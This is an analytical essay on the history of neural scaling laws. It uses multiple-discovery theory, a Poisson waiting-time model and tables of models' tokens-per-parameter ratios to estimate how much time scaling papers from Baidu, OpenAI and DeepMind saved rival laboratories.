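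When a commenter asked in 2020 what had stopped Google and DeepMind from training such models in private, Gwern answered that neither had any such models. His answer was probably right that summer but was out of date by Christmas. Anyone who judged DeepMind by its publications would have dated its first very large language model a year too late. Every count of rediscoveries that relies on publication dates has the same bias.

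It is harder to say when work on Gopher began. Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who moved from OpenAI to DeepMind in October 2019, has written that people who went on to build Gopher started scaling up language models soon after he arrived, but that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". He says they wanted the models for alignment research, which is work on making AI systems do what people intend. In particular, they were interested in schemes where people and AI systems communicate in language and split hard questions into easier ones. They could pursue this without a scaling law, as long as they expected larger models to understand language better.

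Irving was there, and the cause he names does his employer no special credit, but his statement is imprecise. "Soon after" October 2019 could mean November or the following spring, so the work could have started before or after OpenAI's scaling paper. He had just come from OpenAI, so any work that began after his arrival began with some knowledge of OpenAI's thinking, although he doesn't say that he prompted it. It is also unclear whether the push came from talk among researchers before the GPT-3 paper came out, from the paper itself, or from the excitement that summer when people got to use the model. If OpenAI had kept GPT-3 secret, there would have been no paper or public excitement, but researchers might still have talked. Later estimates of how many months GPT-3 saved OpenAI's rivals rely heavily on this one sentence from Irving.

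Gopher's timing also doesn't show whether DeepMind began the project before the GPT-3 paper. Training started six months after the paper, which is quick for a team starting from nothing. But Meta's engineers later completed a whole project to build a model of GPT-3's size in about 78 days, though with better public software. DeepMind could have begun in June 2020 and still started training when it did.

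Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, *The Infinity Machine* (2026), seems to point the other way. One reviewer concludes from it that DeepMind underestimated scaling laws around 2019 and fell behind for a while. In the passage he quotes, Mallaby writes that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and chief executive, and his colleagues disparaged OpenAI's work as "all brute force and no intelligence". Mallaby mentions no formula or date there, so the claim about scaling laws in 2019 is the reviewer's interpretation of a book that itself relied on interviews. DeepMind's leaders also did not dismiss computing power itself. By the reviewer's account, Hassabis sold the company to Google in 2014 mainly because Google could credibly promise enough of it.

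Irving's and Mallaby's accounts are compatible if a small group was scaling up language models while the people who set priorities preferred other work. Such a group would have needed an "organizational push," and GPT-3 would have been a stronger argument for one than any internal graph. DeepMind was convinced by November 2020, since Gopher took nearly twice GPT-3's compute.

DeepMind shows no sign of having had its own scaling formula before 2020, and the split between parameters and tokens it chose for Gopher was close to what OpenAI advised.

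| | Google Brain | DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Ingredients for a very large language model | By 2018, on the evidence of Shazeer's slides | By November 2020 for certain; perhaps by late 2019, on Irving's recollection |
| Its own fitted law for language models before January 2020 | None on record, and Dean's remark suggests there was none | None on record |
| Willingness to spend | A third of GPT-3's compute on Meena by January 2020, but no model of GPT-3's kind | Nearly twice GPT-3's compute on Gopher in late 2020 |

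### Whether OpenAI had found its own mistake

A week after the Chinchilla paper came out, a blogger suggested that OpenAI had already worked out privately that its advice on allocation was wrong. His evidence was that over the previous year OpenAI had stopped making its models larger, had put its compute into improving them for commercial use, and had hinted that GPT-3's successors would not be much bigger. He thought it "very likely" that its researchers had noticed how AdamW, a newer version of the usual algorithm for adjusting a network's parameters, affected their scaling laws.

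This is a conjecture, and nothing public confirms it. The behavior has a simpler explanation. A bigger model is slower and more expensive every time a customer uses it, so a company that had begun selling access to its models had reason to keep them small, regardless of the best split for training. The technical part of the conjecture also looks weaker now, because the 2024 experiments traced OpenAI's error mainly to other causes, so a change of algorithm would not by itself have exposed the mistake.

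OpenAI repeated its original advice in October 2020, so its researchers had only the 17 months before the Chinchilla paper to find the error privately. OpenAI's formula for forecasting GPT-4's loss doesn't show whether they did, because it includes only total compute, not how the company divided it between model size and training data. A dated internal fit would settle the question, as would the sizes and token counts of the models that OpenAI trained in 2021.

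If the blogger was right, the correct allocation was found twice in about two years, which would make it much easier to rediscover than the published record suggests. OpenAI's rivals would have been no better off, because they were still following the advice published in January 2020.

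## A model that turns rediscoveries into months saved

How often laboratories find a result is different from how long a rival waits to learn it, because a discovery kept inside OpenAI or Google counts as a discovery but doesn't help anyone else. A simple probability model connects the two quantities. It draws on the work of sociologists and psychologists who have spent a century counting repeated discoveries and arguing about what belongs in the count.

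### A century of counting

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of nearly 150 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. Researchers call these multiples. The best-known examples are calculus, which Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz each developed, and evolution by natural selection, which Charles Darwin and Alfred Wallace each proposed.

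The sociologist Robert Merton made a bolder claim in 1961. The blog post *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes his hypothesis that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples". On this view, the discoveries that need explaining are singletons, which only one person makes. The historian John Hedley Brooke summarizes Merton's explanation that others would have made these discoveries too if the first discoverer had not forestalled them. If Darwin had not published, for example, someone else would have, and Wallace nearly did.

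Two years later, Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, argued that discoveries become virtually inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and an appreciable number of investigators are paying attention. He noted that people had been rediscovering this idea for at least a century and a half. He also thought that others would eventually repeat a great scientist's discoveries, but that it would take a considerable number of lesser scientists to do it. For scaling laws, the knowledge and tools were in place by 2017. People who think belief in scaling was scarce are in effect arguing that Merton's other condition, enough investigators paying attention, was not met.

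The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton thought that chance explained the pattern better. Suppose that many people could make a given discovery and that each has a small chance of doing so. The number who succeed then follows a Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of rare events:

$$P(k) = \frac{\mu^{k} e^{-\mu}}{k!}$$

Here k is the number of people who make the discovery and μ is the average of k. If μ is 1, a potential discovery has a 37 percent chance of having no discoverer, a 37 percent chance of having one and a 26 percent chance of having two or more. A list of multiples leaves out potential discoveries with one discoverer or none, but the formula can fill in those numbers because the ratio of triple to double discoveries is μ/3, so μ can be estimated from the list.

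In *Abstracts 1-199*, a collection of summaries of his papers, Simonton reports that the Poisson distribution predicts almost all the variation in Merton's list and in Ogburn and Thomas's. He concluded that multiples are rarer than singletons, and rarer even than "nulltons", discoveries that nobody makes, which have a probability of more than a third. He also tested three explanations on 579 multiples and 789 scientists and inventors, and chance did best, followed by the spirit of the times and then individual genius. The Poisson distribution is itself a multiple. According to *Tales of Statisticians*, an early form of it appeared in Siméon Denis Poisson's lectures, published in 1837, and others later developed or rediscovered it, including Ladislaus von Bortkiewicz in 1898.

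If Merton is right, a laboratory deciding whether to publish a result can expect its rivals to find it anyway, but if Simonton is right, there is a fair chance that none of them will, however many multiple discoveries are recorded.

### Objections to the lists

The most serious problem with the lists is that many of the listed cases were arguably not the same discovery. The encyclopedia article *Multiple Discovery* (2026) defines its subject as two or more people expressing a "similar" theory, form, model or invention, which leaves much to the compiler's judgment. Thomas Edison, Joseph Swan and Alexander Lodygin each have a claim to the light bulb, but whether they made one invention or three depends on whether the entry is "electric lamp" or a particular working design.

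In patent records, loose matching nearly doubles the count of reinventions. The economist Matt Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews data on 1.4 million US patents issued between 1999 and 2007. Examiners later used about 14 percent of them as grounds for rejecting another application as not new. But often only some of the applicant's claims overlapped with the earlier patent, and the applicant could narrow them and proceed. Clancy estimates that at most 8 percent of the patents were truly reinvented over a decade.

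Scaling laws raise the same difficulty. A list that treats "scaling laws for neural networks" as one discovery shows four discoverers between 2017 and 2022, but a list of specific results shows four different results, from Baidu's data-scaling curve to DeepMind's split between model size and data, with hardly any found twice.

A list of multiples also can't show how common they are, because its compiler didn't sample discoveries in general. Clancy collects studies that do. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academic scientists and mathematicians, 63 percent said someone had beaten them to a result at least once in their careers, and 1.2 percent said it had already happened to their current project. If people are on average halfway through a project, the chance for a whole project is about 2.5 percent. Structural biologists, who work out the shapes of proteins, deposit their results confidentially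 in a shared database before they publish, so later researchers can see when two teams were working on the same protein. That happened for 2.9 percent of proteins. The rate for patents is far lower. Until 2013 the US patent office ruled on who had invented first when two parties claimed the same invention, and its 1,329 rulings from 1998 to 2014 amount to about 0.02 percent of the patents granted on applications from that period.

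These rates are far below Simonton's. With μ at 1, about 42 percent of all discoveries would have more than one discoverer. The lists draw on famous cases and include discoveries made years or decades apart, whereas the surveys count only near-simultaneous ones. Both differences raise the rate estimated from the lists.

Clancy uses the survey rates to calculate that if somebody else has a 2 to 3 percent chance of publishing a result each year, the chance that nobody does so within 20 years is between 54 and 67 percent. He thinks important ideas are more likely to be rediscovered because they attract more people. The most popular group of related proteins drew almost 50 times as many submissions as the typical group. At a 10 percent yearly chance, which he uses as an illustration, the chance that nobody finds the result in 20 years drops to 12 percent. He considers ideas most fragile when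 they turn out to be important but don't look it beforehand, because few people pursue them.

It is hard to say which group scaling laws belonged to. Baidu's researchers presented theirs as a planning tool, which suggests the idea looked useful but a bit dull. After GPT-3, its importance was obvious to everyone in the field.

Li, Lin and Wu (2025) dispute Simonton's choice of distribution in *Is Science Inevitable?*. They compared four collections of multiples: Merton's 264 cases, Simonton's 1,434, 880 from the protein database, and 624 that they identified among published papers with the help of a language model. All four had a long tail, meaning more discoveries with many discoverers than a Poisson distribution allows. With μ at 1, only about three cases in a list as long as Simonton's should have six or more discoverers. They conclude that multiples are not independent of one another,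 although they still think Merton was right that discoveries are inevitable. Simonton had found a good Poisson fit on Merton's list too. The two results conflict less than they seem to, since most multiples have two or three discoverers and a formula can fit those well while missing the few cases with many. Their 624 cases rely on a loose definition of equivalence, however, which counts papers as the same discovery when each displaces the same earlier paper, as papers by Alan Turing and Alonzo Church both did with Kurt Gödel's work on incompleteness.

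### From a count to a waiting time

The model itself takes one line. Suppose that independent rediscoveries of a result arrive at random, at a steady rate of r per year. The chance that none arrives within t years is then

$$P(\text{none within } t) = e^{-rt}$$

and the average wait for the next one is 1/r years. If a laboratory withholds its paper, and a rival will learn the result from whoever finds it next, 1/r is the average time that the paper would have saved the rival. The estimate of r is the number of rediscoveries divided by the length of the period in which they happened.

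Baidu's paper appeared in December 2017 and DeepMind's in March 2022, about 4.3 years later. Counting the MIT, OpenAI and DeepMind papers as three rediscoveries gives a rate of 3/4.3, or about 0.70 per year, and an average wait of about 17 months. That wait is the average of the gaps between the four papers, which were 21, 4 and 26 months. Counting only one of the three as a rediscovery gives a rate of about 0.23 per year and a wait of about 52 months.

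A critic who accepts none of the rediscoveries can't calculate an average wait, because a rate of zero would mean that nobody ever finds the result. The critic can still rule out high rates. At 0.70 per year, 4.3 years would pass without a rediscovery only 5 percent of the time, so 0.70 is the upper bound on r at the usual 95 percent level. The same rate is the best estimate for someone who counts three rediscoveries. For the critic, the average wait is therefore at least 17 months, and the data give no upper limit on it.

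The table also includes counts of two and four, the middle and loose counts of later groups that found the predictable curve. The last column gives the 95 percent range for the average wait, calculated with the standard exact method for small counts.

| Rediscoveries in 4.3 years | Rate per year | Average wait | Range for the average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | at most 0.70 | at least 17 months | no upper limit |
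| 1 | 0.23 | 52 months | 9 months to 170 years |
| 2 | 0.47 | 26 months | 7 months to 18 years |
| 3 | 0.70 | 17 months | 6 months to 7 years |
| 4 | 0.93 | 13 months | 5 months to 4 years |

These figures illustrate the argument and do not measure the effect of any paper. Even with a fixed definition of rediscovery, the ranges run from months to years, because a handful of events is too few to estimate a rate precisely. The choice of definition also changes the central estimate by a factor of four.

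The waits also vary widely around the average. At a rate of 0.70, there is a 50 percent chance that the next rediscovery comes within a year and about a one in eight chance that it takes more than three. At 0.23, the chance of waiting more than three years is about even. A laboratory that withheld a result might therefore gain almost no time or several years.

A rate of 0.70 means a 50 percent chance of rediscovery each year. Clancy puts the chance at 2 or 3 percent for an ordinary paper and uses 10 percent to illustrate an important one. The rate for scaling laws is probably higher partly because they were unusually easy to find and partly because three is too generous a count. Several well-funded companies were training ever larger networks for their own reasons, and they collected the necessary measurements whether or not anyone plotted them. But the groups also had clear links to one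 another.

The 17 months also apply only when a paper's result is new to the rival. By January 2020 anyone could read Baidu's paper or MIT's, so OpenAI's paper saved rivals no time in learning that error falls along a regular curve. It could save them time on its new parts, chiefly the law for compute. But nobody else published a comparable law for language models before OpenAI did, so the model has no gap between discoveries from which to estimate that saving.

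The model has almost as little data on allocation. There is at most one known rediscovery, DeepMind's paper 33 months after Komatsuzaki's rule of thumb. If that counts, the estimated wait is simply those 33 months. The model also assumes that whatever people rediscover is right. OpenAI's advice was wrong, and a rival that waited for DeepMind's paper instead of following OpenAI's would have been better off. Even a genuine rediscovery of OpenAI's rule would not have made it correct, since Merton observed that scientists have occasionally made the same error independently.

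For the usefulness of very large models, there is no count to put into the formula at all.

### A rediscovery has to reach the rival

People who argue from repeated discovery usually consider only r. They reason that a paper did little harm because somebody else would have found the result within a year or two. This skips a step that Merton identified in 1963, when he called it a fallacy to assume that a discovery becomes public knowledge just by being made. He had in mind published results that other scientists overlooked until someone found them again.

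Komatsuzaki's 2019 advice to grow the model and the data equally comes close to such a case. Developers spent the next two years training models at around one or two tokens per parameter. His evidence was thin, so they can hardly be blamed, but the correct proportions had been published and made no difference.

Secrecy breaks the chain earlier. A rival can learn a result from its own work or from somebody else's, and other people's work helps only if it is published or leaks. If r_own is the rate at which the rival would make the discovery itself, r_others is the combined rate of all the other laboratories, and q is the share of their discoveries that reach the rival, the rate that matters to the rival is

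$$\lambda = r_{\text{own}} + q \, r_{\text{others}}$$

and its average wait is 1/λ. Suppose that the rate of 0.70 is spread evenly over five laboratories, so that each would find the result by itself at a rate of 0.14 per year. If everything the others find reaches it, a laboratory waits 17 months on average. If half does, it waits 29 months, and if a quarter does, 43 months. If all five keep everything secret, each depends on its own work alone and waits about seven years. The luckiest of the five would still have the result after 17 months on average, but the last would need about 16 years.

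Seven years is surely too long for a real laboratory. Researchers change jobs, as Dario Amodei did when he took his experience from Baidu to OpenAI, and friends share news, so q rarely falls to zero. Laboratories also differed in their ability to make the discovery. One that accounted for half of the total rate, as Google perhaps did with its chips and staff, would wait about 34 months if it relied only on its own work. Nobody knows the actual shares, and the estimated wait depends heavily on them.

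The argument that publication is harmless because rivals would find the result anyway depends on at least some of those rivals publishing. Under the formula, it gets weaker as more laboratories stop publishing. In this example, one more paper saves a rival about 17 months if every other laboratory publishes, and about seven years if none does.

Merton's point also bears on the claim that each scaling paper was nearly redundant. He distinguished redundant discoveries, which duplicate another, from superfluous ones, without which nothing would be lost. A result is more likely to be noticed when several papers report it. If a research manager has a 50 percent chance of noticing any given paper, the chance of noticing at least one is 75 percent with two papers and 88 percent with three. A second or third scaling paper with nothing new in it could therefore still speed up a rival that had missed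 or discounted the first.

### Four biases in the count

The number of rediscoveries on record is a distorted measure of r, and the distortions do not all point the same way.

A published paper stops others from looking for the same result. Clancy points out that the people most able to rediscover a result are also the most likely to hear of it, and they then have little reason to continue because the credit goes to whoever was first. Anyone who did measure the power law again in 2021 would have published a replication, which would not count as a rediscovery. This makes the observed rate too low and the estimated waits too long. The size of the effect is unclear. Clancy cites one study of the US patent office's change to disclosing applications 18 months after filing instead of when it granted the patent. Later applications that conflicted with pending ones fell by 5 to 15 percent, so most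 conflicts had causes other than late disclosure. Scientists who compete to be first may respond more strongly to disclosure.

One way around the problem is to look only at groups that finished before they could read the earlier paper. Among the scaling papers, only OpenAI's qualifies, relative to MIT's, and only if its footnote about timing is accurate. The two papers appeared four months apart, which would imply a rate of three rediscoveries per year. But people began talking about parallel discovery because the papers were so close together, so the gap is a poor estimate of the typical wait.

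Counts of independent discoveries miss the ones that were never published. The chemist Henry Cavendish left many findings unpublished, and others later made the same discoveries without knowing of his. Simonton thinks the number of multiples (discoveries made independently by more than one person) may be greatly underestimated, especially those with few discoverers. DeepMind kept Gopher quiet for a year, so even a large project can stay out of the public record for a time, and a fitted curve on an internal slide would do so more easily.

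The true rate of discovery is therefore higher than the count of papers suggests, but discoveries that stayed private inside other labs don't shorten a rival's wait. The count therefore approximates the rate at which a rival could learn the result from others. It does omit the rival's own unpublished work. If DeepMind or Google had privately measured the curve before a given paper appeared, that paper saved it no time, whatever the average for the field.

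Linked discoveries are counted as separate ones, which makes the rate too high. In 1983 two sociologists, Augustine Brannigan and Richard Wanner, proposed a "contagious" version of the Poisson distribution in which each discovery changes the chance of the next one. They expected communication among scientists to lower that chance, as it would if people dropped problems they heard had been solved. Simonton found instead that each discovery made another slightly more likely, as one would expect if later discoverers learned something from earlier ones. This agrees with the conclusion that Li, Lin and Wu drew from the long tails. Historical disruptions of communication also fit this explanation. Clancy describes how the topics of scientific papers on the two sides of the First World War drifted apart while each side's journals reached the other more than a year late.

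Withholding one paper on scaling laws might also delay the next. If the MIT group would not have started without Baidu's paper, a rival denied that paper could not have relied on MIT's appearing 21 months later. The rival would have had to wait for OpenAI's, which came 25 months after Baidu's and was likely in any case because of Amodei's earlier experience. That adds only four months to the delay. Withholding OpenAI's paper could have delayed a rival more, since DeepMind's work depended on it.

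The rate also rises as computing gets cheaper, so a constant rate is wrong over the long run. The Bell Labs group published its curve-fitting method in 1993. If groups had found general power laws at 0.70 per year from then on, about 17 would have done so before Baidu's paper. Instead, the first broad study was Baidu's, 24 years later.

If r doubles every two years and three rediscoveries still occur between December 2017 and March 2022, r must start at about 0.30 per year and end at about 1.34. The average wait for a rediscovery is then 23 months for a result withheld at the beginning of the period and about 7 months for one withheld at the end, compared with 17 months throughout if the rate is constant. A paper published early in the period would therefore have saved rivals more time than one published late. The doubling time is an assumption, and Clancy notes that a missed discovery can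 also become less likely to be made as a field moves on to other questions.

More people studied scaling after 2020 partly because computing became cheaper and partly because GPT-3 drew attention to the subject. Merton had named attention as one of the two things that make a discovery inevitable. Publication therefore caused part of any increase in the rate of discovery, so a rate measured after May 2020 overstates how quickly rivals would have found scaling laws if OpenAI had published neither the formulas nor the model.

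## What rivals trained before and after each paper

Counting papers misses what laboratories discovered but did not publish. Their training runs can reveal some of it, because a developer spending millions of dollars on one model has every reason to use the best ratio of data to model size it knows. If several laboratories had privately worked out the best ratio, their models would have had about 20 tokens per parameter before DeepMind published that figure, and the Chinchilla paper would not have changed their ratios. If each laboratory had run its own experiments and made its own mistakes, the ratios would have varied from one laboratory to another. If they had all followed OpenAI, the ratios would have fallen together after its January 2020 paper and risen together after DeepMind's March 2022 paper.

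The models a laboratory trained can show whether it already knew a paper's result only if that result concerns how to divide compute between model size and training data. They can't show whether it knew the power law itself, because a laboratory that had secretly measured the law in 2019 would have trained much the same model as one that had read about it.

### Tokens per parameter from 2019 to 2023

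Developers did not always publish both parameter and token counts, so some of the figures come from surveys. *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (2023) lists 11 billion parameters and a trillion tokens for T5, and 157 billion tokens for Megatron-LM, an 8.3-billion-parameter model from Nvidia. *Switch Transformers* (2021), a Google paper, indirectly supports the T5 token count by describing 503 billion tokens as about half the text that the largest T5 model used. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) gives the figures for Google's PaLM, and *Examining User-Friendly and Open-Sourced Large GPT Models* (2023) gives those for the three models of 2023.

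Jurassic-1 is a model from the Israeli company AI21 Labs. *Jurassic-1* (Lieber, Sharir and colleagues, 2021) gives its size, and VentureBeat's *AI21 Labs trains a massive language model to rival OpenAI's GPT-3* gives the amount of training text. Komatsuzaki calculated the GPT-2 ratio. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) describes the first Anthropic model.

| Model | Developer and date | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
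|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | OpenAI, early 2019 | 1.5 billion | at least 160 billion, with repeats | at least 106 |
| Megatron-LM | Nvidia, 2019 | 8.3 billion | 157 billion | 19 |
| T5 | Google, October 2019 | 11 billion | 1 trillion | 91 |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI, May 2020 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Gopher | DeepMind, trained in late 2020 | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| Jurassic-1 | AI21 Labs, 2021 | 178 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
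| Research model | Anthropic, December 2021 | 52 billion | 400 billion | 7.7 |
| LaMDA | Google, January 2022 | 137 billion | 168 to 768 billion | 1.2 to 5.6 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia, January 2022 | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 |
| Chinchilla | DeepMind, March 2022 | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |
| PaLM | Google, April 2022 | 540 billion | 780 billion | 1.4 |
| Later research model | Anthropic, 2022 | 52 billion | 850 billion | 16 |
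| Falcon | Technology Innovation Institute, June 2023 | 40 billion | 1 trillion | 25 |
| Baichuan | Baichuan, June 2023 | 7 billion | 1.2 trillion | 171 |
| XVERSE | XVERSE, August 2023 | 13 billion | 1.4 trillion | 108 |

The table leaves out mixture-of-experts models because they use only some of their parameters for each token, so their parameter counts aren't comparable with those of other models. Google's GLaM, for example, has 1.2 trillion parameters but uses only 96.6 billion per token (Du, Huang and colleagues, *GLaM*, 2021).

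The LaMDA row is a range because sources disagree about how many tokens Google's conversation model was trained on. Hoffmann and colleagues list 168 billion, "Emergent Abilities" lists 674 billion, and the 2023 survey lists 768 billion. Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022), who built the model, report in *LaMDA* a collection of 2.81 trillion tokens and a training run of 3.55 × 10²³ operations. By the usual C ≈ 6ND, that run would have processed about 430 billion tokens, or roughly three per parameter. The 168 billion figure would account for less than half of the reported compute, so LaMDA's ratio was probably well above 1.2, though none of the four training-token figures brings it near 20.

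All three models from before OpenAI's paper were trained on at least 19 tokens per parameter. Of the seven models from GPT-3 to PaLM, excluding Chinchilla, five were trained on fewer than two. Brown and colleagues show how large the change was by comparing a 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 with RoBERTa-Large, a 2019 language model with 355 million parameters. Both took roughly 50 petaflop-days to train. RoBERTa must therefore have processed about two trillion tokens, or several thousand per parameter, many of them repeats.

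This pattern fits the third prediction and is hard to reconcile with the first. A lab that had measured the right split between model size and training data would not have built Jurassic-1, Megatron-Turing NLG or Gopher in those proportions, and Gopher was DeepMind's own model.

A rough comparison suggests that the 2020 paper's advice on dividing compute between model size and training data brought little or no benefit to the companies that followed it. With GPT-3's compute and the earlier T5's ratio of training tokens to parameters, a developer could have trained a model of about 24 billion parameters on 2.2 trillion tokens. Epoch AI's corrected version of DeepMind's formula predicts a loss of 2.00 for that model, 2.01 for GPT-3 and 1.99 for the best possible split of the same compute. By this estimate, a rival that ignored OpenAI's advice would have lost no accuracy and ended up with a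 model a seventh of GPT-3's size, which is much cheaper to run. The comparison is rough because T5 has a different design from the models behind the formula, and 2.2 trillion tokens was far more text than OpenAI had collected.

### OpenAI's formula or GPT-3's recipe

A rival could have picked up the mistake from the scaling paper or by copying GPT-3. Of the developers, only OpenAI's researchers attributed their model's proportions to the formula in writing. Brown and colleagues write that, based on the scaling paper, they trained much larger models on many fewer tokens than was typical.

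The rivals' statements are vaguer. Thoppilan and colleagues say that recent work on scaling laws, including the scaling paper and GPT-3, inspired their study, but this explains why they compared models of different sizes. In *Scaling Language Models*, the Gopher paper, Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues (2021) credit OpenAI with the power law and say that GPT-3 realized the predicted gains in practice. They report training for 300 billion tokens but don't explain the number.

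One way to separate the two routes is to calculate the model sizes the formula would have given. Hoffmann and colleagues calculated that it gives 4.68 billion parameters for a run of 10²¹ operations. The sizes for larger runs assume that the best size grows as C^0.73, where C is compute, as OpenAI claimed. The last column shows the size that gives 20 tokens per parameter with the same compute.

| Model | Training compute, as 6ND | Parameters | OpenAI's formula | 20 tokens per parameter |
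|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.2 × 10²³ | 175 billion | about 310 billion | 51 billion |
| Jurassic-1 | 3.2 × 10²³ | 178 billion | about 320 billion | 52 billion |
| Gopher | 5.0 × 10²³ | 280 billion | about 440 billion | 65 billion |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 8.6 × 10²³ | 530 billion | about 650 billion | 85 billion |
| PaLM | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 540 billion | about 1,430 billion | 145 billion |
| Anthropic, 2021 | 1.2 × 10²³ | 52 billion | about 160 billion | 32 billion |

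Every model, including GPT-3, is smaller than the formula recommends. With the constants printed in OpenAI's paper, the gap would be even wider, and the best size for GPT-3's budget would be about 500 billion parameters. Kaplan and colleagues had said that a model at 0.6 times the best size takes little extra compute, so Gopher and Megatron-Turing NLG are close enough that their developers could have used the formula. Jurassic-1 is harder to explain that way, because a developer that applied the formula to its own budget would have no reason to end up within 2 percent of GPT-3's size and train on the same number of tokens. BLOOM, released in 2022 by an open collaboration of researchers, has 176 billion parameters, and Meta's engineers also built a model of GPT-3's size. *New GPT-3 competitor*, a forum post written when AI21 announced Jurassic-1, said that earlier trends had pointed to a successor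 to GPT-3 at least ten times larger.

Smith, Patwary and colleagues also copied settings from GPT-3. In *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022), they say they plotted the GPT-3 models' learning rates against model size and extrapolated to 530 billion parameters. They used the same number of worked examples before each test question as OpenAI had. They describe their project as continuing a trend, and say that the improvements others had gained from larger models compelled them to continue it.

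So the mistake probably reached most rivals through GPT-3's published training details. If OpenAI had released the formula and the model's test scores but withheld the token count and learning rates, its rivals would have had to decide for themselves how long to train. Some would have used the formula, and others might have kept to a ratio like T5's and done a little better.

DeepMind's way of testing Gopher also made the mistake hard to notice. Rae and colleagues trained six models, from 44 million parameters to 280 billion, all on 300 billion tokens. OpenAI had also trained its eight GPT-3 models on equal amounts of text, and Google later did so with three versions of PaLM. In a family like this, the bigger models do better because they get more compute than the smaller ones and just as much text. The developer learns how much size helps, but not whether a smaller model trained on more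 text would have done better with the same compute.

Anthropic is the exception. Its December 2021 model had 7.7 tokens per parameter, and its size was closer to what DeepMind's rule would give than to what OpenAI's would. Jared Kaplan, the first author of OpenAI's scaling paper, had by then co-founded Anthropic with Amodei. The people behind the 2020 advice may have begun to doubt it, or Anthropic may have wanted a model small enough for many experiments, and this ratio alone isn't enough to tell which.

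### Rivalry over size, scarce text and plans already made

Developers may have chosen low ratios of tokens to parameters because they were competing for the largest parameter count. Smith and colleagues call their model the largest "monolithic" language model to date, meaning that it uses all its parameters for every token, and note that it has three times as many parameters as GPT-3. Microsoft and Nvidia also had software to promote. Much of the paper explains how that software splits a network across thousands of GPUs, and training a model that needs more than 10 terabytes of memory was a good way to advertise it. Smith and colleagues scheduled the learning rate to decay over 340 billion tokens but trained for 270 billion, so the model was trained on even less text per parameter than the schedule implied.

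Developers were already competing over model size before 2020. Megatron-LM, T5 and Microsoft's 17-billion-parameter Turing-NLG each set a new size record. The first two were trained on 19 and 91 tokens per parameter, so rivalry alone did not lead their developers to skimp on text. After January 2020, developers also had a respected paper that justified using less text per parameter.

A shortage of text explains OpenAI's choices better than those of its rivals. Brown and colleagues had about 500 billion tokens after filtering. Training a model at 20 tokens per parameter with GPT-3's compute takes about a trillion, so they would have had to reuse text or accept worse text. DeepMind, by contrast, had collected 2.35 trillion tokens and trained Gopher on 12.8 percent of them. Google had 2.81 trillion for LaMDA and 1.6 trillion for GLaM. Du and colleagues trained GLaM without dropout, which guards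 against memorizing, because they had so much more text than they would use.

Smith and colleagues used most of their 339 billion tokens, but their data set was small because they had decided in advance how much they needed. They wanted about 150 billion tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and processed two of its snapshots to get them, whereas OpenAI had drawn on 41 monthly portions. They slightly exceeded their goal even after discarding about 80 percent of that text as low in quality.

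Some runs were too far along to change. Google published PaLM about a week after the Chinchilla paper, so PaLM's 1.4 training tokens per parameter can't show how Google responded to that paper. The ratio does give some indication of how slowly news traveled inside one company. DeepMind, which had the same owner as Google, had its result before it trained Chinchilla, but either the news did not reach the PaLM team or it came too late to matter.

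Timing can't explain the earlier models in the same way. DeepMind started training Gopher ten months after the scaling paper and six months after GPT-3, and AI21, Microsoft and Nvidia started training their models later than that.

### The rise in training data after Chinchilla

The change after March 2022 is clearest in developers that trained models both before and after that date. Anthropic trained two models of 52 billion parameters, the first on 400 billion tokens and the second on 850 billion. AI21 trained Jurassic-1 on 300 billion tokens. Stanford CRFM's *AI21 Labs* (2024), a report on the company's openness about its models, gives the corpus for Jurassic-2 as 1.2 trillion. The evidence that DeepMind's paper caused these increases is their timing and direction. Cheaper computing would also have led to longer runs, but it would have led to larger models too, and Anthropic's stayed the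 same size.

By mid-2023 developers in several countries were training on a trillion tokens or more, and some had gone far past 20 tokens per parameter. Baichuan, a Chinese company, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 171 tokens per parameter. It could have done so while accepting DeepMind's result, which covers only how to get the lowest loss from a fixed training budget. A company may accept a slightly higher loss in return for a model that is cheaper to use.

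By the corrected formula, Baichuan gave up little by training a smaller model on more data. The same training compute, about 5 × 10²², could have produced a model of about 20 billion parameters trained on 410 billion tokens. The formula predicts a loss of 2.06 for that model and 2.08 for the one Baichuan built, which takes a third as much compute to run. Two otherwise identical runs can differ by about as much as the 0.02 gap. Hoffmann and colleagues had mentioned that smaller models also take less compute to use, so a reader could have drawn this lesson from their paper.

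Tokens per parameter is therefore a poor guide to what developers believed after 2022. A ratio of 1 in 2021 showed that a developer did not know the best split of compute between parameters and training tokens, but a developer that knew it exactly could still have chosen a ratio of 171 in 2023.

### Why Baidu's paper had so little effect

The 2017 paper drew no visible response of this kind. Language models grew after December 2017, but they were already growing. Baidu's results implied that text per parameter should rise as models get bigger, but the ratio fell from GPT-2 to Megatron-LM and then rose with T5. T5 is the strongest candidate for influence, because its ratio is high and Sharan Narang and Yanqi Zhou had worked on the Baidu paper before they helped build it. But OpenAI had trained GPT-2 at a similar ratio without them.

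Later papers suggest that even well-informed researchers did not associate Baidu with the discovery. Du and colleagues, including Zhou, credit the shift to larger models and more data to three other papers, including OpenAI's 2020 paper. They cite Baidu's paper only in a list of work on mixture-of-experts models, although it did not study them.

Rae and colleagues write that Rosenfeld's group at MIT found the power laws for recurrent networks and Kaplan's at OpenAI found them independently for transformers. Several of Rae's coauthors, including Jordan Hoffmann and Sebastian Borgeaud, also wrote the Chinchilla paper, which doesn't mention the MIT group. DeepMind therefore knew of the MIT paper at least three months before it published a formula with the same three terms, which makes it less likely that DeepMind and MIT arrived at the formula separately.

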